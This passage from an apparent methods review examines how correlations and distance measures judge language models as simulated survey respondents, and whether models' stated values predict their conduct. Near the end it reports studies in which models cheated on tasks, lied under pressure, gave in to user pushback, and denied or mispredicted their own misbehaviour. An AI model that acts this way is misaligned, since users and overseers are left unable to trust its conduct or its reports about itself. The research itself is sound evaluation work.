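| Trust in the police (0 to 10) | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | −1 |
| Difficulty living on one's income (1 to 4) | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | −1 |
| All six averages pooled | | | +0.84 |

The model puts every country in the wrong order on both questions, yet its pooled r is slightly higher than Qwen's. Rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1 would remove the effect of scale length, but a model could still raise its pooled r by predicting which questions get high answers everywhere. The country profiles have the same weakness, which helps explain why all 30 correlations were high.

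### Countries in reverse order

Qwen tended to rank countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, where the correlation across country means was negative. The correlation was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Ten of the 11 were among the 13 questions on which a low number means strong agreement. People taking the survey see a card with labels, but the model got only a range such as "1-5" and apparently treated 5 as strong agreement.

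Wang tested this explanation by labeling the two ends of the scale in words. On 22 questions, the median correlation was 0.32 with bare numbers and 0.65 with the labels. Llama's correlations changed in the same way. An r of −0.82 was therefore a sign that the model's answers reflected much of how the countries differ, but with the scale reversed. Neither the pooled correlation nor the country profiles showed this reversal.

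### Where the country correlation comes from

Most of the correlation across country means came from the country's name. The median correlation was −0.03 when the description contained only gender, age and birth year, and rose to 0.52 when the country's name was added. The name alone also gave 0.52, while the full description of 20 facts gave 0.44.

Wang also gave respondents the wrong country. On the questions whose numbers run in the expected direction, the median correlation was 0.56 with the right country, 0.40 with no country named and 0.34 with the wrong one. The model was evidently using the country's name, but the experiment can't show whether it drew on knowledge of survey results or on partly accurate national stereotypes.

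The personal details barely helped the model predict individual answers. For comparison, Wang fitted an ordinary regression to the human answers using age, gender, education, income and left-right position, and got a median correlation of 0.21 within countries. The regression had an advantage because, unlike the model, it learned from answers to the question it was predicting, but its result still shows that the details contained useful information. When Wang ran the simulation again, 95% of the variation in Qwen's answers within a country was random. Averaging over 685 simulated people cancels most of that randomness, so country means can correlate well with the survey even when individual answers are predicted poorly.

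Noise explains little of the gap at the country level. Two random halves of the human sample had a median correlation of 0.98 across countries, so noise in the human data limits the correlation to about 0.99. Two identical runs of the model typically differed by 0.06 on a question.

The simple predictor is a bigger problem for silicon sampling. The average of a country's regional neighbours had a median correlation of 0.55, and a version that also used national income per person reached 0.62. A prompt with just the country's name had 0.52, which differs from 0.55 by less than the variation between runs, so the neighbours' average is no better on ranking alone. But it was much closer to the actual answers, which r does not measure. Wang concludes that a researcher who already has data from other European countries gains nothing by adding the model. The comparison would be different for a country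 with no surveyed neighbours.

### Newer models and everyday norms

Wang's two models are small and date from 2024, so larger ones might do better. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the human data, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing or flirting, would be in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked each model to estimate every society's average rating for all 150 combinations.

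The correlation between the estimates and the survey across societies, calculated separately for each combination and then averaged, was 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.24 for GPT-5.4, 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised these averages only to between 0.26 and 0.40, so noise is not the main reason they are low.

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. All four models were relatively good at identifying which societies disapprove of kissing and flirting, but poor at identifying which disapprove of talking or reading a newspaper. The models were more accurate for behaviours that more respondents objected to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over such behaviours.

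Changing the prompt made little difference. Using the local language of the survey instead of English raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 on a subset of societies and situations. Most of the survey's participants were students, so the researchers also asked GPT-5 specifically about students, and its correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Differences between models and differences between methods

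The newest models in these studies have lower correlations than a small model from 2024. Eriksson et al. and Wang both calculated r across countries for one question at a time, so the version of r can't explain the difference. The subject matter is a more likely explanation. Qwen's best results, around 0.80, were for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, which journalists and researchers discuss often, while few people write about how acceptable it is to read a newspaper in a given situation in a given country. The two studies also cover different parts of the world, and nobody has given both sets of questions to the same models.

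Models can be compared fairly within a study that treats them all alike. Replacing Qwen with Llama lowered Wang's median across country means from 0.44 to 0.35, which is more than the variation between runs. The highest and lowest of the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested differed by 0.10. Changes of method had much larger effects. Qwen's answers gave correlations from 0.03 to 0.82 depending on the version of r, and labeling the scale doubled its median on 22 questions. Different researchers got 0.47 and −0.26 for GPT-2 Large on the same Pew survey.

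For this reason, GPT-4o's 0.50 on moral topics is not evidence that it knows more about cultural differences than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.33. GPT-4o's figure is pooled, so it depends partly on knowing that people everywhere condemn theft more than divorce, while Gemini's depends only on knowing how societies differ. OLMo-instruct's 0.63 with its training text is a correlation over 32 American court cases, so it doesn't show whether a model can rank countries.

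Comparisons between populations need the same care. Kim and Baek calculated each country's correlation over 209 questions and averaged the results by continent. Their models were closer to Western countries than to others, especially those in Asia, which they attribute to training on mostly English text. But some populations are easier to predict. Eriksson and colleagues also found smaller errors for more developed societies, whose norms tended to be closer to the typical pattern and to vary more between situations. Adjusting for these two features removed most of the difference, and in some analyses all of it. To separate the two explanations in Kim and Baek's data, a researcher could check how well the average of all other countries predicts each country, and whether the models are still closer to Western countries after adjusting for that.

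## What correlation ignores, and what to report beside it

Suppose the public is closely divided on four proposals, and a model favours the majority position on each far more strongly than the public does. On four other proposals, support is about 70% both among the public and in a second model's answers. The support percentages below are invented.

| | Public | Model | r | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
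| Extreme model | 55, 60, 45, 40 | 95, 98, 5, 2 | 0.96 | 39 points |
| Close model | 70, 72, 68, 70 | 70, 68, 72, 70 | −1 | 2 points |

For the extreme model, the public and the model both average 50. The products of their deviations add up to 1,410, and the squared deviations add up to 250 for the public and 8,658 for the model, so r is 1,410/√(250 × 8,658), or 0.96. For the close model, both average 70. Neither deviates from that average on two of the questions, and on the other two they deviate by 2 points in opposite directions. The products add up to −8 and the squared deviations add up to 8 for each, so r is −1.

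Judging by r alone, the extreme model would seem to predict public opinion better, although its errors are about 20 times as large. Sampling error could also account for much of the variation between 68% and 72% on which the −1 is based, since a share of 70% in a poll of 1,500 people has a standard error of 1.2 points.

### Level, spread and pattern

The average squared gap between two sets of shares has three parts:

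average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (sₓ − sᵧ)² + 2sₓsᵧ(1 − r)

Here sₓ and sᵧ are the standard deviations of the shares across questions, calculated by dividing by the number of questions. The first part measures the difference in level, or average support. The second measures the difference in spread, or how much support varies from question to question. Only the third, the difference in pattern, depends on r.

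| Invented model | Average squared gap | Level | Spread | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town's model with halved support | 962.5 | 900.0 | 11.9 | 50.6 |
| Extreme model | 1,522.0 | 0.0 | 1,491.4 | 30.6 |
| Close model | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

In the town example, nearly all of the halved model's error is in the level, and nearly all of the extreme model's error is in the spread. Both models have a high r because r ignores level and spread. The close model's error is small, and all of it is in the pattern.

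Correlation ignores differences in level and spread, which is useful when they come from the measuring method rather than anyone's opinions, as in the earlier comparisons of survey answers with log probabilities or document ratings. Even when both sides are survey shares, the spread of a model's answers depends partly on the sampling temperature.

When a researcher wants to know what share of people support something, r needs a second measure beside it, because the answer depends on level and spread, which r ignores.

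### Distances between distributions

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It equals the smallest fraction of answers in one distribution that would have to move to other options to match the other distribution. On a two-option question, it is the gap between the support shares, so it averages 0.39 for the extreme model and 0.02 for the close one.

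Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers have to move, which requires options with a natural order. If Pₖ and Qₖ are the two entities' shares of answers on the first k options, the distance is

W = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

Dividing W by the number of steps between the two ends of the scale gives a result from 0 to 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each entity's share on option j, written pⱼ for one and qⱼ for the other, with the average of the two, mⱼ:

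JSD = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ/mⱼ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is larger for the same data.

Suppose 40% of people trust the courts a great deal, 30% a fair amount, 20% not much and 10% not at all. Two models each put 20 points too few on "a great deal". One model adds those 20 points to "a fair amount", and the other adds them to "not at all".

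| Model's shares | Total variation | Wasserstein (0 to 1) | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 20, 10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 20, 30, 20, 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Only the Wasserstein distance takes into account that "not at all" is three steps away from "a great deal". The Jensen-Shannon figure would be the same if the options came in any other order. It is higher for the second model because tripling a share from 10% to 30% is a large relative change.

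For options without an order, such as religions, Wasserstein distance would depend on how the pollster listed them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* therefore uses it for ordered questions and total variation for the rest. The two measures are compatible because total variation is the Wasserstein distance when all options are equally far apart. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon distance and the average of the two.

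Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ), is also common, but it is infinite if any option has answers in p and none in q, which happens easily with a few dozen replies from a model. It also changes when p and q are swapped, and *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that this could change a study's conclusion. The paper adds that no distance has a natural threshold for "large", so a distance needs a baseline just as r does.

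### Lin's concordance

Lawrence Lin introduced the concordance correlation coefficient in 1989 to check whether one measuring method could stand in for another. As *A methodological framework for assessing agreement between cost-effectiveness outcomes* explains, perfect agreement in Lin's sense means that all the points on a chart lie on the 45-degree line through the origin, where x equals y. Pearson's r is 1 if they lie on any rising line. The formula is

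concordance = 2sₓᵧ / [sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

where sₓᵧ is the covariance, the average product of the deviations. The result runs from −1 to 1 and is never further from zero than r.

For the extreme model, the averages are equal, so concordance is 2 × 1,410/(250 + 8,658), or 0.32. *Myocardial blood flow quantification by Rb-82 cardiac PET/CT*, which compares two programs for measuring blood flow in the heart, expresses concordance as r times a correction factor for bias. For the extreme model, r is 0.96 and the factor is 0.33, which again gives 0.32.

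For the close model, concordance is 2 × (−8)/(8 + 8), or −1, no better than r. The formula is equivalent to 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the value expected if the two sets of shares were unrelated. The close model's average squared gap is only 8, but unrelated shares with so little spread would have an average squared gap of 4. Concordance measures error relative to how much the questions differ, so it can't show that an error is small in absolute terms.

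| Measure | Extreme model | Close model |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.96 | −1 |
| Cohen's r_c, with a reference point of 50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.32 | −1 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.39 | 0.02 |

Cohen's coefficient works well for the close model, because the model and the public are on the same side of 50% on every proposal, but it doesn't reflect the extreme model's exaggeration. Of the four measures, only total variation shows both that the extreme model's error is large and that the close model's is small. However, the extreme model's score of 0.39 doesn't show that it ranks the proposals in exactly the right order.

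Software packages differ over whether to divide the variances and covariance in concordance by n or n − 1. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), which compares 30 models' average scores in two groups of patients, uses n − 1. The choice matters when there are few questions and the averages differ. For the halved model in the town, concordance is 0.33 with n and 0.39 with n − 1.

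Research on automatic essay marking gives some idea of how much correlation and agreement differ in practice. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed 65 studies, taking a correlation from 22 and quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between grades, from 38. For two graders of the same essays, this kappa equals Lin's concordance calculated with n rather than n − 1. The correlations were slightly higher, as expected, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. But the two sets of figures come from different studies, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much r overstates agreement.

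### Different measures, different verdicts

Libovický tested how much the choice of measure affects comparisons between models and survey data. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. One measure was the mean squared difference between the model's average answers and a country's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer distributions.

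Libovický had Mistral 7B write out its reasoning before answering. The model's mean squared difference from the US survey was 0.022 with sampled replies and 0.188 with greedy decoding. For comparison, the American and British surveys differ by 0.009, and the German and Iranian ones by 0.069. Changing only the decoding method moved the model from about as close to Americans as other Western countries are to nearly three times the distance between Germany and Iran.

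The two measures sometimes disagreed about which method was better. When Llama 3 8B answered with a bare number, sampling lowered its mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but raised its divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. The Pearson correlation between the measures was 0.47 over all models, languages and countries, 0.83 for Mistral alone and 0.28 for Llama 3. Libovický calls the agreement weak in the abstract, which seems to understate the overall result. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so the measures often ranked the set-ups similarly even when the sizes of the differences didn't match. Noise could also explain part of the disagreement. In a test with Llama 3, the mean squared difference settled after about 100 sampled replies, while the divergence needed several hundred.

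A larger conflict appears in Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They asked six models to reproduce the results of a survey of 20 specialists who monitor computer networks for attacks. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the models' distributions looked close to the specialists'. By chi-square divergence, most looked far away, and the ranking of the models changed. Chi-square divergence is

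χ² = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²/qⱼ

where p is the model's distribution and q the specialists'. Dividing by qⱼ gives great weight to options that few people chose. Suppose the specialists split 50, 45 and 5 over three options and a model splits 40, 40 and 20. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.04. Chi-square is 0.48, and 0.45 of that comes from the option that only 5% of the specialists chose. Giarimpampa and colleagues converted the measures into similarity scores, 1 − JSD and 1/(1 + χ²), which would be 0.96 and 0.68 in this example. They attribute the poor chi-square results to models giving too many answers to rare options.

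That explanation is reasonable, but chi-square is unstable for a survey this small. One specialist out of 20 accounts for 5 percentage points, so an option with 5% could easily have had 0% or 10%, and at 0% the formula divides by zero. The two similarity scores also have different scales, so values of 0.96 and 0.68 do not by themselves show a conflict. The change in the models' ranking is better evidence of one.

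Correlation and distance can identify different models as the outlier. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write essays, speeches and other texts about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled how strongly each text supported or opposed the proposal, and the researchers averaged the labels into a position from −2 to 2. They compared every pair of models by both Pearson's r and mean absolute difference, because two models can rank proposals alike but differ in how strongly they argue.

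| Model | Average r with the other five | Average absolute difference from the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Large | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| ChatGPT's model | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Grok has the lowest correlation because it supported different proposals, especially on migration, crime and gender. ChatGPT's model has the largest distance because it hedged. For 77 of the 107 proposals, most of its texts were neutral, but it otherwise favoured much the same proposals as the other models. Reporting only correlation or only distance would have missed one of these findings. The labels are less certain, since Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking them against human judgement.

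The comparison with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties used distance alone. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52 points, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Reporting r as well would have helped. The parties' positions were always −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that was neutral on everything would be closest to the party with the most moderate positions, whatever its policies. The models also hardly ever opposed a proposal unless the prompt asked them to, perhaps because a request to write about why Sweden should adopt the euro invites a supportive text. A general lean towards support affects the distances but not r.

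### How answers go together across people

No measure computed from the answer distributions of separate questions, whether r, concordance or a distance, can show whether the same people hold two views. Suppose half of a population supports higher taxes and half supports stricter immigration rules. These could be the same people, in which case a party offering both policies could appeal to half the voters, or the two halves might not overlap, in which case nobody wants both. Each question's answer distribution is the same in either case.

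Libovický proposed the self-correlation distance to detect such differences. For every pair of questions, he correlated the answers across respondents. This shows, for example, whether people who want religion to have a larger role in society also think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He did the same for a model, treating each run through the whole questionnaire as one respondent. The distance is based on the squared differences between the two tables of correlations.

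This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. Mistral's reasoned, sampled answers were the closest to the US survey on the other two measures, but their distance was 1.62. The same set-up with Llama 3 did worse on those measures but had a smaller distance, 1.29. The correlations between Mistral's answers were much stronger than those between people's, as they would be if every respondent held a consistent ideology. Random error in the correlations also increases this distance, so the comparison with countries is fair only if the model completes the questionnaire about as many times as there are respondents.

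In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was a prompt describing the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group's forums. On individual questions, OpinionGPT matched the World Values Survey's answer distributions more closely than prompting did for eight of the ten groups.

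The model answered each question separately, so there were no simulated individuals whose answers could be correlated across questions. Instead, for each pair of questions, the researchers correlated the average answers across the ten groups, once for the survey and once for the model, and then compared the two tables of correlations.

| Compared with the survey's correlations | Pearson's r | Typical error |
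|---|---|---|
| Group described in the prompt | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Survey answers shuffled among groups | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Two halves of the survey | 0.999 | 0.01 |

Both methods did only a little better than shuffled answers. Williams and colleagues conclude that describing the group in the prompt reproduced the structure slightly better than OpinionGPT did, but this is true only for r, as OpinionGPT had the lower root-mean-square error. When they grouped the questions into 12 topics, prompting did better on both measures, with an r of 0.24 against −0.02 for OpinionGPT. These results describe how opinions differ between groups, which may not match how opinions are related within a group.

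How well a model reproduces one aspect of the data poorly predicts how well it reproduces another. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people who had answered two psychological scales, one about whether the world is just and one about gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. He used 252 combinations of model, settings, prompt format and personal details. He checked whether each combination ranked the participants correctly, matched the distribution of scores, and reproduced the correlation between the scales, which was 0.26 among the real participants.

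The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Combinations that ranked people better on the just-world scale also tended to match its distribution better, but they had somewhat larger errors in the correlation between the scales. A sample of 85 is small, and Cummins found that two random halves of the real participants typically differed in this correlation by 0.24, nearly as much as the simulations differed from a half (0.26). The human data are therefore too noisy to identify the best combination, but the simulated correlations still vary widely with the researcher's choices.

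Errors in this structure can lead to false discoveries. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models play real Lithuanian employees and answer 68 questions about work. They tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third. None appeared in the human data, but four were significant in the simulated data. A prediction rule fitted to simulated answers also did worse on real employees than guessing the average for everyone, whereas a rule fitted to real answers explained 28% of the variance.

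### Ranking, distribution and significance

*RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard set of four scores for simulated surveys. It calculates each score within a question and then averages it over questions.

- Top-rank match is 1 if the simulation's most popular option is also people's most popular one, or is statistically tied with it, and 0 otherwise.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation over the options, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
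- Total variation distance measures the error in the shares.
- Distribution homogeneity is 1 if a chi-square test finds no significant difference between the two distributions, and 0 otherwise.

They include both rankings and shares because a good result on either can hide a failure on the other. For example, a split of 51 to 49 and a split of 99 to 1 have the same ranking. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered existing surveys in the role of 1,000 people, whose descriptions came from sources such as film reviews and shopping histories. The shares below are percentages.

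| Question | People | Simulation | Top-rank match | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on big cities: too much, about right, too little (in the dataset's order) | 16, 26, 58 | 0.5, 1, 98 | Yes | 0.41 |
| Do you limit how much sugar you eat? | 57, 43 | 34, 66 | No | 0.23 |
| Which statement is closer to your view? | 53, 46, 1 | 45, 54, 1 | No | 0.08 |

On the question about cities, the simulation correctly identified the most popular answer, but gave it nearly all of the responses, compared with 58% among people. On the question about the two statements, the simulation's shares were off by only 8 points, but its most popular answer was not the one most people chose.

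Distances can also favour a simulation that contains no information about opinions. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, a baseline that spread its answers in a bell shape over the options, whatever the question, had an average total variation distance of 0.25 from the human answers, compared with 0.31 to 0.38 for Claude. But Claude matched people's most common answer on 67% to 77% of the questions, while the baseline did so on only 45%.

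Łajewska and colleagues then applied their scores to another team's model, which had extra training on World Values Survey answers. The training lowered total variation on 82.5% of the questions. On 45.9% of those improved questions, the model's most popular option still differed from the one most people chose. Someone choosing between products or policies would care most about this error.

The paper describes a rescaled rank correlation of 0 as no correlation, but its formula, (r + 1)/2, gives 0.5 for no correlation and 0 for a completely reversed order. A score of 0.49, which one set of simulated people received on questions about family and relationships, therefore means the rankings were unrelated. When a question has only two options, any within-question correlation is either -1 or 1, so the rescaled score can only be 0 or 1.

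The result of the homogeneity test depends heavily on the number of answers. A gap between 50% and 54% is far from significant with 100 real and 100 simulated people, but clearly significant with 5,000 of each. Almost every question failed in the main tests, including the one with an error of 8 points. A researcher could raise the pass rate by simulating fewer people. Setting an acceptable margin in advance, as in the equivalence test described earlier, would be more informative.

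RADIUS doesn't cover how answers to different questions correlate across people, or whether the model's support rises and falls with the public's from one question to the next. The across-question r measures the second, so it would add information to the set.

### Choosing measures for a purpose

Any study that reports an across-question r should also give the average and standard deviation for both the model and the humans, along with the average gap, which all fit on one line of a table. From r, the averages and the standard deviations, a reader can calculate the average squared gap and Lin's concordance, and see whether the error is in the level, the spread or the pattern. The right measure beyond these depends on how the answers will be used.

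| Purpose | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which proposals are more popular than others | Across-question r | Averages, standard deviations and a scatter plot |
| Compare scores that have different units | Across-question r | The coding of each question |
| Check whether a model takes the same side as the public | Cohen's r_c | The share of questions on which the majorities agree |
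| Forecast the shares themselves | Total variation, or Wasserstein distance for ordered options | The same distance for a simple baseline |
| Predict the most popular option | Top-rank match | The number of close contests |
| Replace human ratings with a model's on the same scale | Lin's concordance | The average difference |
| Study how opinions relate to one another | Difference between the tables of correlations | The same difference for two halves of the human sample |

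Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out that different uses of simulated respondents have different requirements. A pilot study may only need the direction of an effect to be right. Deciding how many people to recruit for the real study also requires the right effect size and variation. Replacing the human sample requires the whole joint distribution to be right. The best of their 37 models scored 0.81 on their combined measure, no better than a statistical model fitted to other employees' answers (0.82). The real answers of the same people scored 0.89.

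## What a correlation says about a model's values

Xu and colleagues take the weak correlations between models' answers and those of survey respondents as a sign that researchers need better ways to align models with "human-centered values". By the same reasoning, a strong correlation might suggest that a model shares the public's values. That would follow only if the model's answers were consistent, matched its behavior, and were more than a prediction of what people think. Even then, the public's values might not be the right ones for a model to have.

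### Do the answers hold steady?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the answer scale and, separately, switched between asking for the number of an option and asking for its text. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries compared, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

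In another test, the models rated pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as long-term and short-term thinking. Asking the models to give reasons before rating moved their average preference between those two values by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Shifts like these may leave r unchanged, but changing the response scale can affect it directly. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, in pairs. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose the neutral midpoint every time. Every country then had a score of 0.50, so r with any human ranking would be undefined. If only the four-point scale had been used,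 r would have had a value, and a reader might have taken it for a fact about GPT-4o's values.

Pikuliak (2024) warned in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* that survey answers can look more meaningful than they are. He re-examined the finding by Durmus and colleagues that an early Claude model answered most like people in Western and South American countries. A hypothetical model that gives every option an equal share, without reading the question, had an average similarity of 0.664 to the countries' answers, compared with 0.659 for Claude. Spreading answers evenly doesn't raise the across-question r.

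Another of Pikuliak's examples applies to any measure. Researchers had tested an older model, RoBERTa, for gender stereotypes by checking whether it preferred "soft" or "determined" in a sentence comparing girls with boys. When Pikuliak swapped the girls and boys in such sentences, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.95. Gender had barely affected the model's choices, so its scores were weak evidence about stereotypes. Opinion surveys allow a similar check. If a model agrees that the state should ban handguns and also agrees that it should allow them, its answers don't show a position on handguns.

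Much of the instability in models' answers comes from causes that researchers can control. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave four families of models many versions of each question and measured how often a model gave its own most common answer. The average was 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for opinion questions. Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect, lowering the figure for opinion questions to 0.33, compared with 0.89 for paraphrasing the instructions and 0.93 for swapping in synonyms. Without the option-order test, the averages would be 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinion questions.

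Even the 0.33 may be too low. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels, such as Roman numerals, back to the original letters. For shuffled options, they mention only tracking the correct answer, which opinion questions don't have. If they compared letters without matching them to the original options, a model that kept the same opinion would be counted as changing it. In any case, balancing the order of the options, as described earlier, deals with this problem.

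People's answers aren't perfectly stable either. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), 47 people answered a few dilemmas twice in one session, with the four options in a different order the second time. They made the same choice 69% of the time.

Researchers usually deal with unstable answers by averaging over several wordings of each prompt. Huang and colleagues used five. Averaging makes r more reproducible, but as Shen and colleagues point out, using more prompts doesn't settle whether an answer reflects an inner "belief". If a model backs a policy under half of the wordings and opposes it under the other half, its average support is reliably 50%, but it has no settled view. Researchers should therefore report how much the answers vary between prompts as well as the average. Careful measurement can then mostly solve the problem of instability, but the harder objections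 apply even when a model's answers are stable.

### Do the answers predict conduct?

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They showed each model every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, asked which it preferred, and ranked the recipients from its choices. In separate conversations, they asked for advice on where to donate and counted refusals. They also set reading questions and longer computer tasks, telling the model that success would earn money for a particular recipient.

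Huang and colleagues gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They then gave the same participants dilemmas from the online forum Reddit, each with four possible actions that served different values. The proportion of choices that served each value formed a second profile to compare with the questionnaire answers.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine tests of behaviour that matters for safety, including giving in to a user's pushback, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each test had many situations. Nine models, three of them run both with and without extra reasoning, predicted how often they would show the behaviour in each situation.

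| What the models stated | What they did | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred recipients | Advised users where to donate | 0.94 to 0.98 | Slama and colleagues |
| Preferred recipients | Gave donation advice without refusing | 0.57 to 0.83 | Slama and colleagues |
| Preferred recipients | Answered reading questions correctly | −0.24 to 0.64 | Slama and colleagues |
| Importance of ten values | Chose actions in dilemmas | 0.32 | Huang and colleagues |
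| Predictions of their own behaviour | Behaved in nine tests | 0.04 | Blandfort and Pawar |

The correlations in the first three rows are Spearman's, and the others are Pearson's. The correlations fall as the behavior gets further from the original question. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so the near-perfect correlation for advice partly measures consistency. The result still matters because giving advice is a large part of what chatbots do, and the models followed their preferences without being told to.

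On reading questions, two models were more accurate when a preferred recipient would benefit, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. Even where the correlation was 0.64, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. On the longer tasks, Slama and colleagues found no effect, although they had too little data to detect a small one.

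The study of ten values offers the strongest challenge to inferring a model's values from its correlation with people. The models' average questionnaire profile correlated with the human average at 0.91, and their average choices correlated with people's at 0.99, which would usually count as excellent alignment. But the questionnaire predicted choices poorly, both for the models (0.32) and for people (0.41). A researcher with only the questionnaire results could have reported the 0.91 and learned little about what the models would do.

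That weak link is uncertain because each correlation covers only ten values. A single r of 0.32 over ten points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79. The dilemmas may also partly explain the weak link. GPT-4o and a Qwen model wrote the possible actions. If the actions for security were generally more practical than those for tradition, both people and models would choose them more often, whatever they valued. This would raise the correlation between models and people while weakening the link between values and choices.

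In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into requests for advice that tested the same tendencies. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in situations where people's own choices were divided.

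A low correlation between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas is not always evidence of a contradiction, because the result also depends on how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026), by Mahajan and colleagues (not the paper on Asian public opinion with the same short title), compares 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values with their choices in dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to questions about their values, the Spearman correlation rose for many of them (from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B). Forcing an answer where a model has no clear preference adds noise. But when the models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

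The figure of 0.04 needs similar care, because on some tests models denied that they would ever misbehave. A prediction of 0% in every situation has no defined r, and Blandfort and Pawar counted it as zero. But even when the models saw the exact test items, the correlation rose only to 0.24. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour much better, at 0.53. These tests asked models to predict their own behaviour, so they don't directly test opinion surveys. Still, a model's view on the death penalty is even further removed from whether it will lie under pressure.

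### Expressing a view or predicting people

Training can raise a model's correlation with people without improving its values, or lower it without making them worse. Shapira and colleagues found that base models nearly always predicted people's choices in multi-round games better than the assistant versions did, apparently because people in these games retaliate. Few people would take a base model's high r as evidence that it values revenge.

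The timing within the games also points to retaliation. In the first round of bargaining, before there was anything to retaliate against, the assistant version had the higher r in 61 pairs of models and the base version in 32. From the second round on, the base version led by 82 to 4. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the assistants, which trailed by 105 to 3 across bargaining and negotiation. So the assistants' r was not lower simply because they gave their own choice when the researchers wanted a forecast.

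Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that rewards responses people approve of, which shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to act. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium, the standard game-theoretic solution. The assistants' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 and the base models' at 0.28, which would explain why the assistants predicted people's choices better in these games. If this explanation is right, making a model fairer or more cooperative could lower its correlation with people in one setting and raise it in another.

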